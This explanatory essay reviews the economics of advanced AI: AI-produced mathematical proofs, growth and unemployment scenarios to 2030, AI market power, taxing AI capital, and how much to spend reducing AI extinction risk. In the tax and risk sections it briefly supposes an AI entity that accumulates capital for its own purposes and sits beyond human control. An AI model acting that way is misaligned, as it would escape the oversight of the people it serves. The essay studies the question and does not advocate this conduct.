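In September 2025, Jones wrote that superintelligent AI could speed up progress enormously in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking. He expected much smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work.

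On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are out of practical reach. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction, Scott Aaronson reported in his blog post *The Mathocalypse*. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in the proof-checking language Lean was ready the next day, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional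 spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras covered it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

These results fit the prediction well. Salaries make up nearly all the cost of mathematics, so *r* is close to the share of tasks still done by humans, and a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about 68 percent of human tasks. AI can now find proofs of the most difficult kind, and software can check them, which matters because they would otherwise pile up waiting for human referees.

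The results do not measure how much faster mathematics as a whole is advancing. All four problems had already been stated precisely. People still choose many of the questions and have to understand the answers before building on them. Jones's formula also measures progress per dollar, so a proper test would require data on what the proofs cost.

AI has also produced impressive results in biology and materials science, but they come at an earlier stage of the work. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning system, predicts the shapes of proteins, and the company's GNoME proposed about ten times as many stable materials as were known before. In a talk for the San Francisco Fed, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones said that such discoveries often start a research process rather than finish it. Someone still has to make the material, or find a compound that acts on the protein and test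 it in cells, animals and people. If that work takes half of a field's budget and AI can do none of it, progress can become at most four times faster. Jones gives no figures on whether new drugs have arrived any faster since AlphaFold, so his claim about these fields has less evidence behind it than his claim about mathematics.

### Three paths to 2030

Jones's multiples come without dates. In their September 2026 scenarios paper, Korinek and colleagues trace three dated paths for the US economy but don't assign them probabilities. The Anthropic Institute, part of an AI company with a stake in the subject, published the paper, and its measure of current AI use comes from the company's own model, Claude. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Benjamin Jones were among the outside economists who commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions, according to its *What will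 our economic future look like?*.

In the model, output depends on many tasks, with bottlenecks of the same strength as in Jones's main examples. AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers. The model leaves out advances in robotics. Each scenario specifies how many tasks people or firms do with AI, how much more productive AI makes them, how often it replaces a worker instead of assisting one, and how many new tasks appear. Displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations, and unemployment rises when they leave cognitive work faster than other employers hire them.

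| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP relative to no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
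| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, labor's share of income falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so total labor income is almost the same as it would be without AI. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and wages in other occupations are 33.6 percent higher because those workers have become relatively scarce. By the paper's calculation, a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would make up the cognitive workers' loss.

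AI's effect on the average wage depends heavily on how readily the economy can add capital such as data centers. Under the main assumption, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than it would be without AI. If the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly to its return, the average wage is 9.2 percent lower than without AI, even though Restrepo finds that total wages rise in the long run.

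Very little of the growth comes from faster research. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas grows only about 1.2 times as fast, at 2.02 percent a year instead of 1.67, and by 2030 it is just 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. The model assumes that research gets a set share of GDP, so AI helps science mainly by enlarging the economy that funds it. In the model, new ideas also do not improve AI. The extreme scenario is therefore not an upper limit on the growth AI could produce. Korinek's group calls its estimate of AI's effect on research a likely lower bound, and more than one reviewer told Anthropic that the model may underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

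The researchers also had the polling firm Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Of these, 39 percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, and 40 percent said it never would. The researchers fed people's answers about AI's abilities, use and effects into the model. The median results were close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, growth of 5.3 percent, a labor share of 57.2 percent and unemployment of 4.6 percent. However, only 3,259 people answered every question the calculation needed, and the results were close partly because the researchers took the settings they had not asked about from the substantial scenario.

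### The evidence so far

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI has had only small effects on employment and productivity so far. Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly reflects changes that predate generative AI. AI's clearest effects are a surge of investment in data centers and higher prices for inputs such as memory chips. AI use is growing quickly, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. The researchers did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the autumn's mathematical proofs, and they expect most of the transition to lie ahead.

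These findings cannot distinguish between the three scenarios, because all three start from the same point in mid-2026, when people or firms do about 1.4 percent of tasks with AI, and diverge mostly after 2027. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI's capabilities improve and spread, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

Past automation offers another way to judge the scenarios. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles I. Jones, a co-author of the scenarios paper, and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at individual tasks. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to machines. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up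 to 2023, even with the same improvements in existing machines. Jones and Tonetti call bottlenecks "weak links".

In the model, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth eventually accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. This happens only when machines take over the last weak links, the tasks that still hold back output.

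The historical estimates are rough. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks businesses had automated and when, and they warn that the numbers may change. They have already lowered their estimate of the machines' advantage from 5 percentage points a year or more in the January draft to 3 in the March version.

The gap between 2.5 percent growth in 2075 and 15 percent in 2030 comes mainly from different assumptions about how fast automation will happen. Korinek's group assumes in its extreme scenario that AI does almost half of today's cognitive work within four years, while Jones and Tonetti project the pace from past trends. A blogger who heard Charles Jones speak objects to that method in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). The blogger gives Jones's fastest case as 13 percent growth by 2040 and argues for at least 30 percent,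 expecting automation to come sooner than Jones allows. The mathematical proofs make a break with past trends easier to believe, at least for work that people can do entirely on a computer.

Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains will be delayed. He adds that the dangers may come sooner, because someone who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory needs to break only one link.

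## Market power, tax revenue and spending on AI safety

In chapter 4 of the volume, *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model a country that buys its AI from a foreign company with market power. Part of what the country saves by using AI goes abroad as payments to the supplier. They suggest that the model also roughly fits a country with its own AI companies if few of its people receive the profits.

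### "Double harm" in countries that import AI

The model's economy has two sectors. Firms in one can replace their unskilled workers with AI, and the people who lose their jobs crowd into the other, where each additional worker adds less output than the one before. Their wages can therefore fall even if AI is cheap. A second harm comes when the AI supplier raises its price. Because each firm in the model either uses AI or doesn't, a modest price rise makes goods more expensive without bringing any jobs back. Economists would usually expect a higher price to help displaced workers, because some firms would start hiring people again.

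The supplier can charge firms both for each use and for access. Usage fees raise the cost of every unit, while access fees keep some firms out of the market and leave customers with fewer products. If a regulator caps one fee, the supplier raises the other. The main limit on the supplier is that firms could go back to employing people, which the fall in wages makes more attractive.

The country's overall gain depends on how far production costs fall, how many products remain on sale and what happens to domestic income. AI usually makes the country better off when fees are low, but welfare falls if the income and variety lost because of the fees outweigh the gains from cheaper production. Displaced workers suffer the second harm if goods made with AI are a large enough part of spending and the other sector can easily replace skilled workers with unskilled ones. If that sector needs skilled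 and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, a higher AI price can help unskilled workers. Athey and Scott Morton present the model as a research agenda and don't estimate which case is more likely.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), by contrast, find that an AI company concerned mainly with labor-market stability should charge more than the profit-maximizing price in the short run, especially if its product may displace low-income workers. High prices can protect workers as long as they slow adoption. In the double-harm case, firms have already adopted AI and would not give it up over a somewhat higher price.

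### Local knowledge and central control

AI could also concentrate decision-making. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is local and hard to pass on, such as which of a shipper's trucks are half empty this week. In chapter 12, *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by recording such knowledge and letting one decision-maker process far more of it.

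Their model has a headquarters and local managers, as in a café chain. Whoever owns an asset has a stronger position when the parties divide the profits, and so has more reason to invest effort. If only the manager can hold the local knowledge, the ovens are useless to headquarters without the manager, and total profit is higher when the manager owns them. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own both. With two managers, central ownership is then certain to be better if

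*λ* > 1 + 3*a*,

where *λ* is how many times more productive effort becomes when headquarters runs the cafés jointly, and *a* is the fraction of their productivity that managers would keep if they worked alone. If *a* is 0.2, *λ* must exceed 1.6. Processing capacity matters in larger chains. With 100 cafés and the same *a*, the threshold is 2.4 if headquarters can handle only half of them, and 1.2 if it can handle them all.

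Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples come from older information technology. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell each store when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. These cases show the mechanism is real but are weak evidence about what much more capable AI would do, particularly if store managers had it too.

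Goldfarb, the discussant, observes in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that a franchise's headquarters holds much of the hard-to-transfer knowledge, such as marketing and supply-chain skill, while the local work follows a manual. AI could give that knowledge to the franchisee, who might then leave the chain. He also expects AI to spread quickly and to let one person do the work of whole departments. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, but they think central control still has the advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another.

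Firooz (2026) offers some support for Goldfarb. In a calibrated model, industry concentration is likely to fall if AI use rises from its current level, because smaller firms adopt it and take customers from the incumbents. Whether concentration falls therefore depends largely on whether small firms can get AI as good as large firms have. Goldfarb notes that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why small firms could not.

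### Why taxes on wages would raise less

Rich countries raise most of their revenue from labor income. If labor's share of income heads towards zero, as in Restrepo's chapter, so does the most that a tax on wages can raise as a share of output. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the volume's chapter 15, express that maximum as

*R*/*Y* = *L*/(1 + *εL*),

where *L* is the labor share and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their hours when a tax lowers their pay. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output at a labor share of 60 percent, and 18 percent at a labor share of 20 percent. US taxes of all kinds now come to about 25 percent of GDP. On these numbers, wage taxes could no longer raise that much once the labor share fell below about 29 percent. Even the extreme scenario for 2030, with a labor share of 45 percent, stays well above this level.

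In what Korinek and Lockwood call stage 1, labor matters less but people still consume most of what the economy makes, so governments can tax consumption. A constant 25 percent consumption tax is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. Unlike a tax on the ordinary return to capital, it does not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. In the model, replacing that capital tax with a consumption tax can make everyone better off.

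If labor income disappeared, a very high consumption tax that paid for equal transfers could make people's consumption as equal as the government wanted without slowing growth. Korinek and Lockwood don't take this extreme result literally, because high rates encourage evasion and push people towards untaxed activities, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. When such problems limit the consumption tax, some tax on capital income becomes worthwhile. Governments could also tax rents, meaning returns above what is needed to attract investment. Land, radio spectrum, unique datasets and monopolies all yield rents, but in practice rents are hard to tell apart from ordinary returns.

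Raising all current US revenue from a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent, which is high but not far above what some countries already charge on top of their income taxes. A bigger difficulty is that the model contains only one country. If AI profits go to foreign owners, as in Athey and Scott Morton's chapter, a domestic consumption tax misses whatever those owners spend abroad.

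### Taxing AI that accumulates capital for itself

In stage 2, consumption taxes fail too, because AI systems reinvest most of what they produce or use it for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood model this as an AI entity that owns all the capital. They also have in mind a small group of owners who already consume as much as they want. The government takes a fraction *τ* of the entity's capital each year, after the entity's own spending, and people live on the proceeds. The best rate is

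*τ* = 1 − *β*,

where *β* is the weight people give to next year's well-being relative to this year's. With the common estimate of 0.96, the rate is 4 percent. Suppose the AI's capital is worth $100 trillion and grows to $120 trillion within a year, after its own spending. The tax gives people $4.8 trillion and leaves $115.2 trillion to grow.

The AI's productivity does not appear in the formula because it has two opposite effects. Faster capital growth makes each untaxed dollar worth more later, which is a reason to tax less now. But it also makes people richer later, so they will need the money less, and that favors taxing more now. The two effects cancel exactly if well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being.

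Agrawal and colleagues call it a "profound insight" that the rate depends on human patience and not on AI productivity. In a footnote, however, Korinek and Lockwood say that the most realistic case is one in which people care more about keeping their consumption steady over time. Productivity then matters a great deal, as their general formula shows when *β* is 0.96 and the elasticity of substitution over time is 0.5:

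| Annual return on AI capital, after the AI's own spending | Best tax, logarithmic case | Best tax, steadier consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 4% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 4% | 20% |

At a 20 percent return, the higher tax gives people $12.7 trillion in the first year of the example instead of $4.8 trillion. The AI's capital then grows by 7 percent a year instead of 15, so after about 14 years the lower tax would give people more each year.

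Korinek and Lockwood judge popular proposals by whether they tax consumption or investment. In stage 1, they favor taxes on AI output (tokens) and robot services that people buy for themselves, with exemptions for business use. Taxes on owning computers or robots would discourage productive investment, so they treat these as a fallback until stage 2, when most wealth is in such machines. A robot tax might still help earlier by steering inventors towards technology that complements workers, but only until labor loses most of its value. Public investment funds that own shares in AI companies could act as insurance, since they pay most if AI succeeds.

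Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, thinks governments are better prepared for these changes than the chapter suggests. He points out that most rich countries already tax consumption, and that nearly all tax capital income, whatever the theory recommends. He argues that taxing the owners of capital helps people accept the economic system as legitimate, which may be worth more than the lost investment. He worries most about displaced workers, doubts that a universal basic income would be enough, and suggests subsidizing work that people find meaningful. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research finding that tying support to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work.

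Weinzierl also asks why an AI beyond human control would "allow" anyone to tax it. The model doesn't explain this, since it assumes the entity pays whatever the government demands. The formula is more useful if a few very rich people or a public body own the capital, because a law could still bind them.

### What a lower risk of extinction is worth

In the volume's final chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) uses the value of a statistical life to assess how much people should pay to prevent a possible loss of control of AI. Governments use this value to convert small changes in the risk of death into money. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is roughly the figure US agencies use.

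If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent. The calculation counts only people now alive. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending to reduce catastrophic risks, without any appeal to the interests of distant generations.

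The 5 percent figure assumes that money can remove the whole risk. In a March 2025 draft, Jones drops that assumption and derives a condition for the best share of GDP to spend, *s*:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is $10 million divided by annual consumption per person of $56,000, or about 180. With values for effectiveness and risk that Jones considers low, the result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent.

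His full model starts from a 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 percent. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 percent and varying the other inputs widely. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP and is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. It is zero in a third of them, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. The Jones (2025) slides for the September conference repeat these results. The published abstract still includes the claim that spending at least 1 percent is justified in most cases, and the editors' introduction gives the baseline as around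 16 percent.

### A check on the 15.8 percent

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but it lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The mismatch comes from the length of the period. The draft counts ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls. But it measures the value of life as 180 times *one* year's consumption, and then treats the figure as a multiple of what people consume over all ten years. This makes safety look ten times as valuable relative to its cost. Solving the same equations with both sides measured over ten years gives very different answers:

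| Assumptions | Best annual spending in the draft | Same equations, consistent periods |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| Risk of 1% (baseline) | 15.8% | 0 |
| Baseline, plus some weight on future generations | 29.5% | about 5% |

By a rough recalculation, some spending would be worthwhile in only about one simulation in six. Large sums would then be justified only if the initial risk were higher than Jones's baseline of 1 percent. A risk of 5 percent would justify spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year, and a risk of 10 percent would justify 15.8 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. His conclusion could still be right, but it depends on accepting such estimates, which his baseline seemed to make unnecessary.

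### How much risk can money remove?

The effectiveness of safety spending is the weakest input, since no data support the assumption about what spending a year's GDP would achieve. This assumption matters even for the smaller sum of $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of US GDP, which Jones calls straightforward to justify in his slides. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, puts that proposal at the center of the conference's debate on extinction. Counting only the American lives saved, ten years of this spending would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by 0.03 percentage points, say from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. Jones's baseline assumption implies a reduction of only 0.012 points. Safety research would therefore have to be about two and a half times as effective as he assumes, which is quite possible, but nobody has shown it.

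In *Existential AI risk*, the discussant, Chevalier (2025), compares AI with asteroids, another threat to everyone at once. She estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion to lower the ten-year risk of a deadly impact by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. Her comparison shows what governments have been willing to pay, which may differ from what they ought to pay. Spending on asteroid defense is also easier to justify, because engineers know how to deflect an asteroid, as NASA demonstrated in 2022, while the methods for making AI safe are much less well defined.

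Chevalier adds that countries may leave others to pay for AI safety, and that if one country restrains its AI industry, a rival may speed up. More spending could even raise the risk, which Jones's equations don't allow for. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* notes that many people working on AI risk accuse one another of having made it worse, and worries about what $100 billion a year would do.

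Estimates of current spending are crude. The post's title implies that spending is more than a thousand times too low. If the target were 1 percent of US GDP, or about $290 billion, actual spending would be below $290 million a year. Growiec and Prettner, whose related model also supports spending very large sums, describe current spending as "close to zero dollars" in their post *The Economics of p(doom)*. Neither estimate is audited, and any total would depend on how much of the AI companies' own work counts as safety. Even if actual spending were ten times higher than these estimates, it would be far below $100 billion.

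Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. Korinek and Lockwood's objection to compute taxes in stage 1 does not settle his question, because they consider such taxes only as a source of revenue and explicitly set existential risk aside. If building more computing capacity endangers other people, discouraging some of it would be a benefit of the tax.
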